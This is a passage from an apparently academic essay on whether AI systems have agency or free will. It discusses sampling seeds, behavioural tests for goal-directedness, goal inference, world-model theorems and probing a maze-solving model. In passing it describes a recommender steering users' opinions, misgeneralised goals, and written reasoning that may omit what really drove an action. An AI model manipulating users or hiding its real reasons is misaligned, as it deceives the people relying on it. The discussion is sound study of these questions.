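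A functionalist will also ask why building one's own parts should matter to choice. A patient with a pacemaker and a feeding tube depends on other people to stay alive, but she can still decide whether to continue treatment. Farnsworth could correctly reply that her body made the brain she decides with, but this doesn't show that a manufactured part doing the same job would make her less free.

Some philosophers apply the requirement of life to agency as well. According to *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, one school holds that intentionality, the capacity of a creature's states or activity to be about things, arises from the way living organisms produce and maintain themselves. On that view, a language model can't have goals, so an inspector won't find any. But the step from maintaining oneself to having a purpose needs an argument. *What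 teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (2026) notes that, for Kant, parts serve a purpose when an idea of the whole guided their production, as with artefacts. A watch spring has a purpose because a watchmaker had the watch in mind, but nobody had the bacterium in mind, so if its parts have a purpose, they must get it in some other way.

Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, includes a feature of living things among the six capacities but doesn't require life itself. This feature is "endogenous drive", an internal need that sets an agent's goals and moves it to act without waiting for a stimulus. Organisms evolved such needs because they had to survive, but Verschure thinks people can engineer comparable forms of control. A robot that stopped work to cool an overheating motor or find a charger would have at least a simple version of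 this drive, and an inspector could find the mechanism responsible by examining the robot's program.

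## Whether a deterministic program can choose otherwise

An inspector who finds the mechanism that sends a robot to its charger may also find that the robot's state a moment earlier had already fixed what it would do. Many incompatibilists would then say that the robot could not have kept working and so did not stop freely, though this need not count against its agency. Inspection seems able to settle whether the earlier state fixed the action, because a program's instructions specify what happens next in each state, whereas nobody can check whether one state of a brain fixes the next.

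### One choice and ten seeds

Suppose the booking assistant has narrowed its search to two trains, A, which is cheap, and B, which is fast. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) separates two processes by which a language model produces each token. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure then picks one according to those probabilities. Here the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. The sampling procedure takes a number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise.

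On an ordinary computer, the number comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same series, so if seed 1 produces 0.13 and the assistant books A, it will book A every time someone repeats the run with that seed. If seed 2 produces 0.96, the assistant books B. An engineer who tries ten seeds might find that seven lead to A and three to B.

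Could the assistant have booked B on the run with seed 1? The weights, the user's request and the seed together determine that it books A, but someone who knows only the request and the probabilities would say that B had a three in ten chance. Beckers describes a similar pair of readings, a "literal" one that includes the deterministic machine and an "idealized" one that treats the token as truly random and ignores how the computer picks it. He prefers the idealized reading for explaining what a model might have written in reply to a different question, which is a different purpose from deciding whether the model is free.

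The generator could be replaced with a device that fires single photons at a half-transparent mirror. According to List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, each photon has a 50% chance of going through, and even the whole past of the universe appears not to settle whether it will. A string of these results, written as binary digits, can serve as the number between 0 and 1. The assistant's present state would then no longer fix what it does next. The network would still calculate 0.7 and 0.3 from the same weights, and the bookings would look the same. Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, say that pseudorandom numbers are so close to random ones that people can't tell them apart.

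The inspector could easily miss this change, because the program's instruction to fetch a random number can be identical whether the number comes from a formula or from a photon. To find out which, she has to trace the instruction to the hardware. Even if she finds the mirror, she needs to know whether quantum events are really undetermined, and List points out that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, hidden variables fix each photon's path in advance. So she can tell from the code alone that a choice is deterministic only if the code also specifies where the number comes from, for instance by fixing the seed of a known generator.

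Finding a source of chance in a program does not show that more than one option is open to it. If an engineer sets a model's "temperature", which controls how much its output varies, to zero, the model will (at least approximately) always produce its most probable token. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) found that under some conditions models are nearly deterministic even at higher temperatures, where the random number generator still runs but almost every seed leads to the same answer.

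### Chance in the right place

Libertarians about free will hold that nobody can choose freely unless the future is open. They would deny that the pseudorandom assistant chooses freely. The version with the mirror meets this first requirement, but the openness must also come at the right point, which for Kane is the moment of choice itself.

In the assistant, chance comes in only after the network has compared the trains, if comparing is what it does, and that chance comes from equipment around the network. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that language models are bad at choosing at random in specified proportions, although the most powerful ones can do it if given a random seed.

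In 1978 Dennett, though not a libertarian, suggested a better place for libertarians to put chance. Information Philosopher's *Daniel Dennett* describes his model, in which a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind and a determined process then chooses based on them. For example, a traveller might happen to remember a nine o'clock meeting, and once she does, she is bound to take the fast train.

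Language models that write out their reasoning before answering have something like this structure. Each token the sampler picks feeds into the next step, so one draw may lead the assistant to write about the meeting and another to write about the budget, and the booking may follow almost inevitably from what it wrote. If the mirror replaced the generator, real chance would enter where Dennett put it. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such a process is not deliberation, because a model that generates several lines of reasoning and selects one does not recognise them as reasons. That may be true, but it depends on what the network does with the considerations once they are in the text, which an inspector cannot learn from the sampling procedure.

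The standard objection to libertarians is that chance gives an agent no more control. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) recounts how the physicists Arthur Eddington and Arthur Compton welcomed quantum mechanics as a source of freedom in the 1920s and 1930s and later backtracked. Lloyd notes that people usually toss a coin when they can't make a decision themselves, so the toss determines the outcome and they don't.

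Suppose two copies of the assistant have the same weights, the same request and a mirror each, and one books train A while the other books train B. The copies were exactly alike until the photons reached the mirrors, so nothing about either copy explains why it booked one train rather than the other. Mele has raised this difficulty about people, as the problem of luck, and Kane admits that it is serious for his view. Keshet applies it to language models, arguing that randomness brings "indeterminacy, not authorship".

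This shows that chance is not enough for free will, which most libertarians would grant, but not that free will is possible without chance. An inspector who sides with the libertarians can therefore rule out free will by finding that a system is deterministic, but she can't establish it by finding a photon detector.

### Turing's roulette wheel

Turing was interested in this question from his schooldays. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, reports that Turing borrowed Eddington's book on physics from the school library several times. In an early unpublished essay, Turing wrote that people have a will that can determine what the atoms do, probably in a small part of the brain.

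By 1951 Turing treated the matter very differently. In a broadcast called *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which Proudfoot quotes at length, he said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, whereas a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He saw two possible answers. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or we may really have free will although no one could tell from our behaviour, in which case a machine that imitates us is "a mere sham". He did not know how to decide between them. Either way, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, and he suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium.

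Turing then added that this was "not really even necessary", because it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. His example in 1948 was a machine that uses the digits of π to make its choices. Anyone who inspected the machine would immediately see how it chose, but Turing was asking how to make a machine appear free, and π does that as well as radium. He did not think that real chance would make the machine free either. In his 1950 paper he noted that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself".

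Proudfoot thinks Turing also had a positive view, that free will is like colour. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and a machine has free will if it seems to a suitable observer to originate its actions. This observer is the machine's teacher, and Turing wanted to forbid the teacher detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. If Proudfoot is right, an inspector is the wrong person to judge, because she knows too much about how the machine works.

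This reading fits the remark that radium is unnecessary. However, Turing's clearest statement of this kind was about intelligence, and Proudfoot has to extend it to free will through what Turing wrote about surprise and learning machines. Others, including Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, believe Turing kept looking for an answer in physics.

### Two levels of possibility

Many compatibilists would say that the assistant could have booked B, even with the seed fixed, because it would have done so if it had been aiming for speed. An inspector can test this by keeping the seed and changing the request. List thinks this weakens the idea of free will too much. He wants real forks in the road, and argues that a deterministic program can have them. Applied to the ten seeds, his argument goes like this:

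1. A fine-grained description of a run includes everything that affects the outcome, down to the seed. Relative to that description, only one booking is possible.
2. A coarse-grained description includes only what matters to the assistant as an agent, such as that it aims to keep the fare low and represents A as cheaper. All ten runs fit this description.
3. Relative to the coarse-grained description, both bookings are possible, because some of the runs that fit it lead to A and others lead to B.

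List illustrates this with a diagram of a system that passes through six moments. At the fine-grained level, each path runs from start to finish without branching. He then lays a grid over the paths and treats all the states in one cell as a single coarse-grained state, much as physicists assign a gas one temperature although its molecules could be moving in countless ways. Paths that share a cell can end up in different cells later, so the coarse-grained paths branch. Whether a system is deterministic therefore depends on the level of description.

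List holds that free will should be assessed at the level of agency, where we talk about beliefs, goals and options. Replacing the pseudorandom generator with a mirror changes what is possible at the fine-grained level, but at the level of agency either train was an option before the change and still is. For List, then, finding that the code is deterministic does not settle whether the system could have chosen otherwise.

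The obvious objection is that the second level only describes our ignorance. The seed was 1, so the assistant was going to book A, and B seemed possible only to people who hadn't looked. List has three answers:

- The sciences that deal with people treat options as real and can't do without them, and in his view we should believe in whatever our best explanations can't do without, unless it conflicts with the rest of science.
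- The objection changes the subject. It says that the fine-grained state fixes the outcome, which he accepts, whereas his claim is that the coarse-grained state does not.
- There may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent, and in such a world nobody could say which level gave the real answer.

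The third answer does not help much with a program, because the inspector can read the seed at a lower level. The second is correct but limited, because openness of this kind is very common. If a pack of cards is described only as shuffled, any card may be on top, even though the exact order allows only one, and nobody thinks that the pack has a choice.

List would agree, because a pack of cards isn't an agent. He distinguishes randomness from the indeterminism of having options, where an agent could take several courses and picks one because it endorses it. The ten seeds look more like randomness. The assistant has the same aim on every run but books the more expensive train on three of them, so the seed rather than the aim makes the difference between A and B. This counts against the assistant meeting List's condition of causal control. He could say that the draw is part of how the assistant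 makes up its mind, and that its intention controls everything it does afterwards. The assistant would then control the booking, but the seed would still have determined which intention it formed.

### Whether a free choice has to be unpredictable

People sometimes confuse being undetermined with being unpredictable. A pseudorandom generator is completely determined, yet nobody without the seed can predict its next output. Lloyd argues that this kind of unpredictability explains why we feel free, and that it would exist in a fully deterministic world.

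He calls anything that takes in information and gives a yes-or-no answer a decider. Suppose a method could work out any decider's answer to any question within the time that deciders have for answering. Someone could then build a decider that used the method to predict its own answer and gave the opposite one. It would say yes if it was going to say no, which is impossible, so there is no such method. Any general way of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. If deciders have unlimited time, no general method can tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision. This follows from Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether a computer program will ever stop.

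Lloyd turns this into a test that a decider sets itself, with four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions?

A decider that can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate anything. A phone's operating system seems to pass, since it allocates memory to itself and other programs and cannot predict what its procedures will decide without running them.

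Lloyd says the test is about believing oneself free. His theorem is about methods that work for every decider, so it doesn't make any particular decision hard to predict. For example, at a restaurant in Santa Fe he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

Krumm and Müller (2021) argue in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that how long a prediction takes has no bearing on real freedom. They imagine a cook, John, who one morning thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his flat and his brain and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer to calculate what he will have for breakfast. The computer may finish before John gets up or long after he has eaten. If a correct prediction threatens his freedom,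 it must do so in both cases, because when the computer finishes has no effect on how he decided.

They suggest that the key question is whether the computer could have predicted John's choice without representing his thoughts about his wife. If it could, he has reason to worry that those thoughts were not the source of his choice. But if every successful prediction has to reproduce those thoughts, the computer has only run another copy of John. They conjecture that most computations can be predicted only by reproducing them, but have not proved it.

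Their question is useful to ask about the booking assistant. Anyone with the weights, the request and the seed can predict its booking by running a duplicate. This doesn't count against the assistant, because the duplicate goes through all the same states. A prediction that was reliable without using the price at all would count against the assistant.

List agrees that a predictable choice can be free. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know he will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant, but he thinks the choice is still up to him. People are often predictable because they have understandable reasons for what they do.

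The example is hard to reconcile with List's diagram. If every fine-grained state in which he has that dislike leads to a soft drink, then the coarse-grained paths don't branch, and by the diagram's definition he couldn't have ordered wine. List can't dismiss this, because he concedes that free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency. The same problem arises for the assistant when its temperature is zero and it books A every time. List could answer that an option is open to an agent if the best theory of its behaviour includes that option among those it chooses between, even if no state leads to it. But then running the assistant with a thousand more seeds would not show whether it could have booked B.

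## What behaviour alone can show about agency

Running the booking assistant with a thousand more seeds might show whether it is pursuing a goal, though it may not show whether the assistant could have chosen the other train. Most people who deal with an AI system can't see its weights, so they can judge it only by its behaviour. Several researchers have tried to turn the everyday judgement that something is pursuing a goal into a test that an outsider could run.

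### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's contrast between predicting a system from its mechanism and predicting it from its goals. A "device" description lists how the system responds to each input. An "agent" description names what the system is trying to achieve and leaves the observer to work out the moves. One can describe any system in either way, so Orseau and colleagues ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable:

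P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, applied by an observer who starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely.

They tried the formula on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a table that gives the probability of each move in each context (what is in the square ahead, and which way the triangle last moved). An agent description names one of the balloons and assumes that the triangle takes a shortest route to it, apart from some mistakes. Nobody knows the probabilities in the table or the rate of mistakes beforehand, so the calculation averages over all the possibilities.

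Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, and each is the only best move towards the magenta balloon. The probability of all ten being correct, averaged over every possible rate of mistakes, is 1/11. The four balloons are equally likely to be the goal, so the magenta one contributes a quarter of that, or 1/44. The other balloons can only add to this, so A is at least 1/44.

The value of D depends on the route. If the balloon is at the end of a straight corridor, the triangle moves right ten times, each time with an empty square ahead and having just moved right. All ten moves fall in the same context, so the formula for the device descriptions gives 3! × 10!/13!, or 6/1716. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 0.87.

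On a winding route, each move might occur in a context that has not come up before. With no earlier pattern to draw on, a table of reactions gives each move a probability of 1/4 and the whole ten-move route 4^−10, or about one in a million. The probability that the system is an agent is now above 0.9999. Bennett's unity condition works in much the same way, because attributing a goal is justified by how it unites episodes that otherwise have little in common.

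The results of Orseau and colleagues' grid experiments mostly match what an observer would think. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, as was one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent by odds of more than 900 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, 30 more than necessary, but was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple table of reactions led there. A triangle that switched to a different balloon halfway looked more like a device until Orseau and colleagues added agent descriptions that allow an occasional change of goal.

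The straight corridor shows a weakness in the calculation, since a ball rolling along it would make the same ten moves and get the same 0.87. If the ball rolled 20 squares towards the balloon, the figure would rise above 0.95. This happens because the calculation treats every table of reactions as equally likely, instead of giving simple rules like "keep going" a higher probability.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that favours descriptions a short computer program can express. That would help with the ball, but adding a program that works out the best moves for a given goal turns any agent description into a device description. The added program has a fixed length, so the device description is never much longer than the agent description, which weakens the contrast between them. They suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This restores the contrast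 but makes the result depend on how much computation the observer can do. They accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

Their test can also classify a system as an agent when it does not search for a plan. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a network that can pick strong moves without looking ahead. A description of this network as a device would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network that really does no searching is not an optimizer, however well it plays.

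### Changing what the actions do

Someone who suspected that the triangle was only a rolling ball could move the balloon and see whether the triangle changed course. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes to what it does.

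Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that heads right can get the cheese by reaching the right-hand square and finding it there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping left and finding it there (0.25 × 0.1), so its total probability of getting the cheese is 0.70. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the cheese or the ice.

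| Situation | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads right | Chance if it heads left |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese moved: p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ice changed: p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese will go right in the first situation and left in the other two, if it has had enough trials to learn about the change. A mouse that goes right in all three fails the test, even though it does as well as any mouse could before the experimenter interferes.

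The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter can make the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it keeps adapting, it seems to like being in a particular square for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so stops the water as well as any system trying to stop it could. They object that Orseau and colleagues' approach could count the rock as an agent, since it uses only what a system actually does. The rock fails their own test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They also point out that Orseau and colleagues' approach can't work for a system with a single two-way choice, because no description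 in terms of a goal could be simpler than stating the choice. The mouse has only such a choice, and it passes Kenton and colleagues' test easily.

The definition can also reveal an aim that a system's designers meant to leave out. People worry that a content-recommending program will push users towards extreme views because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues note that companies usually build such a model from data on past users' behaviour. If people's opinions responded differently to the recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the program's policy. By their criterion, the program may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

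### Frozen policies

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the policy. Training in a different world would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training is over, nothing can alter the policy, so the finished program generally doesn't count. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their direction to whatever made them.

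A language model is harder to classify, because its weights are frozen but it can still adapt within a conversation. Suppose a fault on the railway's website swaps two buttons, so that "Cancel" books a ticket and "Book" cancels it. The booking assistant presses "Book", reads that it has cancelled the ticket, and from then on presses "Cancel" whenever it wants to buy one. The assistant has responded to a change in what its actions do, without any change to its weights.

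Whether the assistant passes depends on what counts as its policy. If its policy is the complete rule leading from the whole conversation so far to the next token, the assistant fails, as the thermostat does, because that rule was the same before and after it discovered the fault. The assistant passes if its policy is how it books tickets at a given stage, since that did change.

The stricter reading seems too strict, since one could also describe a person as following a single fixed rule that determines what she does next from everything that has ever happened to her. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually change their behaviour if they learned that their actions had different consequences, and they note that one can just tell people about the change. One can also tell the assistant about it. On the more lenient reading, a frozen language model can be an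 agent for as long as a conversation lasts. Unless it has some kind of memory, it will have to discover the swapped buttons again in the next conversation.

Block's lookup table also counts as adapting under the lenient reading, because its list of sensible conversations includes sensible replies to news about faulty buttons. Anyone who agrees with Block that the table is mindless will have to look for more than adaptation.

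The test's result also depends on which features of the situation the tester records. If she leaves the cheese out of her model, the mouse's position will show up as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and they report that even the number of agents can vary. Some learning systems have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that rates them. The method finds two agents if the tester models both parts, and one if she treats them as a unit. It also mistakes a person and a robot helper with the same goal for a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error to fix.

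### Goals and beliefs that behaviour leaves open

Both tests assume that an agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, behaviour gives very little information about goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions. For any behaviour and any goal, there is some planner that connects them. If a traveller always books the cheapest train, for instance, there are at least three ways to explain it:

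- She wants to save money and is good at it.
- She wants to spend as much as possible and always picks the worst way of doing so.
- She doesn't want anything, and booking those trains is just what she does.

All three explanations fit every booking she has made or ever would make, so watching her for longer won't show which one is right. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose, the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

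Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal what that person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. The explanation that a person wants nothing is about as simple as possible, since it consists of the behaviour itself and an empty goal. The explanation that a person wants to waste money takes hardly any more code than the sensible one, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. They argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the implausible ones, because it has to describe all the ways people are biased and forgetful. Yet people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that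 they did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

The absurd explanations cause little trouble in practice. If someone put a minus sign in front of every score in Shannon's chess program and made it choose the lowest total instead of the highest, it would play the same moves. Nobody would conclude that it was now trying to lose and failing, so at least some of these rival explanations seem to be the same explanation written differently. Plausible rivals are harder to rule out. An AI assistant that books a slow, expensive train may have an unexpected goal, or it may be trying to save money and misreading the timetable. We have a good idea of which mistakes a human assistant is likely to make, but we often lack this knowledge about an unfamiliar machine. Looking inside the machine could show which kind of mistake, if any, it was making.

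A competent system with a known goal can still be hard to predict, because its behaviour may not reveal what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its patients are of five equally common kinds, which nobody can tell apart. Treatment A works for two of the kinds and treatment B for three, so the system prescribes B. Doctors then want to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the same level.

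Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that give the same results for the original patients. In the first model, B would work for four-fifths of the new patients and A for one-fifth, while in the second, A would work for four-fifths and B for two-fifths. The system's record so far is equally good evidence for both models, so it doesn't show which one the system learned, or whether the system will keep prescribing B or switch to A.

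Bellot and colleagues prove, however, that a system's past behaviour sometimes rules out certain choices in a new setting, and that experience of several settings narrows the range further. But if we know only that something has changed, not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. Prediction becomes harder still if the system has picked up a goal slightly different from the one people trained it on, like the network that learned to look for red things instead of doors. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour can't reveal whether a system "intends" to be fair, in the sense of believing that a decision would turn out equally well for the same person if she belonged to a different group.

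These results concern what one can infer from a system's past. The doctors could simulate patients who take the second drug and see what the system prescribes, just as a tester could paint the doors blue.

### Systems that learned from people

Bellot and colleagues remark that people are tempted to describe an AI system in mental terms whenever it behaves consistently across many tasks. Language models give people a particular reason to resist this at first, because they learned from human writing. People write about comparing fares and finding other routes after a cancellation, so a system that could only produce plausible continuations of such writing would also compare fares and find other routes. Orseau and colleagues' formula would probably favour describing that system as an agent, but the goal it identified might be a typical traveller's goal that the system was reproducing.

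Ordinary bookings are therefore weak evidence, and the swapped buttons are better, because very few people can have written about a website where "Cancel" means "Book". The more odd situations the assistant copes with, the less copying explains its success. To continue the story plausibly, it has to work out what a traveller who wanted a cheap ticket would do in circumstances that no traveller has described. It is hard to see how it could do that reliably without representing both the circumstances and the wish for a cheap ticket.

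The assistant makes real efforts to get real tickets, though a sceptic can still say that the wish for them belongs to an imagined traveller, much as Block thought that a robot calculating what you would say had no thoughts of its own. If the system represents a goal and chooses actions because they serve it, it meets the definition of agency used here, whether it learned the goal from examples or in some other way.

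### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act. The booking assistant might write that the user wants a low fare, that train A is cheaper, and that it should therefore book A. Because this text is itself output, the reasoning in it may accompany the action without influencing it, even though it appears to show the assistant's goal directly.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning influences which action it chooses. In 396 mismatched pairs, the researchers combined the prompt for one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. They then measured how likely the model was to choose each action. The action that matched the reasoning had a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, while the action that matched the prompt had a probability of only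 0.13 to 0.17. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce an effect of this size. The reasoning had less influence when the model already strongly preferred an action.

This is good evidence that what a model writes can make a difference to what it does, which is the kind of dependence that List's causal control requires. But the text can omit other influences, like the hints in the experiments that Konigsberg cites.

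A model may have a goal that it never mentions. When it does mention one, the goal deserves much more weight if editing the sentence that states it changes the model's action than if the action stays the same.

### From behaviour to structure

A system with nothing like a goal inside it could in principle pass all these tests, as Block's table does. But perhaps such a system could exist only if something with goals had produced it. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like structure in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. Agent-like structure might mean a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

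The conjecture allows for lookup tables. Someone would have to work out the moves in Shannon's chess dictionary, and the obvious way to do it is to run the searching program, so the structure is in the process that produced the dictionary. The clause about attention covers another case, in which a very simple program prints every possible chess dictionary, nearly all of them useless. Whoever picked out the brilliant one would need a way to recognise good chess, even though nobody designed that dictionary.

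*Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, discusses the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has agent-like structure. If this is mostly true, an outsider could put limits on how much of an agent a system is by watching its behaviour. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail thinks those would be less dangerous. According to Dovetail, interest in the problem grew after another researcher, John Wentworth, described a version of it and offered a bounty for progress.

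On Dovetail's version, agent-like behaviour is evidence about what an inspector will find inside the system, but on Garrabrant's she may find only a lookup table, because the agent-like structure was in the people who filled it in.

Neither version is precise enough to prove yet. Dovetail calls the conjecture "pre-formal", and the obvious ways of making it precise would make it uninformative. One could define agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only agent-like structure can produce, but then the conjecture would be true by definition. One could also count any process that favours some outcomes over others as a search. Evolution would then be the agent-like structure behind a wasp's fixed routine, and the conjecture would hold for the wasp without revealing anything about what goes on inside it.

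Mathematicians have made more progress on the world model than on the goal or the search. W. Ross Ashby and Roger Conant's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller does not act at random. A controller that did the same thing in every situation could count as a "model" in that sense.

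Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a series of steps. The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states, can see the current state, and can get from any state to any other. They prove that anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can work out how the world responds to its actions.

The method relies on either-or goals. To find out what the mouse has learned about the ice, an experimenter could give it two levers. If it presses the left one, it gets cheese for slipping at most five times in its next 20 moves. If it presses the right one, it gets cheese for slipping more than five times. If the mouse has a one-in-four chance of slipping on each move, the left lever is the better choice. If the experimenter lowers the limit from five slips to four, the right lever becomes better. A competent mouse will therefore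 change levers at that point, so she can tell, without seeing it slip, that it slips about four or five times in every 20 moves.

If the true probability of some outcome is P, the error in her estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an outcome with a probability of 0.25 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, goals of up to 101 steps give an error of no more than about 0.065. With 10,001 steps, the limit falls to about 0.0065. Even an agent that fails most of the time must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

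Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. The theorem therefore depends on the agent having long-term goals, and a system like a thermostat could do its job without a world model.

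The original proof covered only agents that never act at random and can see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two levers and we would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that do not act at random, simpler goals with only two alternatives are enough.

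Oddly, the extended theorem applies even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the best strategy for these particular goals is to choose the right lever and then wander at random, since there is no time limit. The agent has to know which lever offers the better odds, but it may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it wouldn't need to know the hidden probabilities.

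This falls short of the model of the world that Garrabrant had in mind, which an agent consults when it decides what to do. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. The same questions would draw the same probabilities from a lookup table that listed the correct lever for every bet, even though the table never calculated any odds. To find out whether a system consults a model, someone would have to change the model inside it and see whether its choices change to match.

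## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Researchers have searched the activations of several trained networks for a model of the surroundings, a goal or a plan, then altered what they found to see whether the network acted differently. The results are clearest for a small network that plays one game and patchier for language models.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a behavioural test with inspection of gpt-oss-20b, the language model described earlier. The researchers gave the model a square grid as text, with A for its own position, G for the goal, # for walls and an underscore for open squares, and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. On each turn the model received the current grid and chose up, down, left or right. The 300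 grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. The model tried each grid ten times.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the system's moves were the best available, and on the largest 78.7% were. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in the densest mazes were wrong. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the system following a simple habit, such as heading right whenever possible.

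Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it wrongly took the key to be useful for reaching the goal or had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

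To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained probes to identify what was on a given square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Repeating this for every square produces a map. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was right about 39% of the time. A nonlinear probe, which can detect more complicated patterns, was right about 70% of the time.

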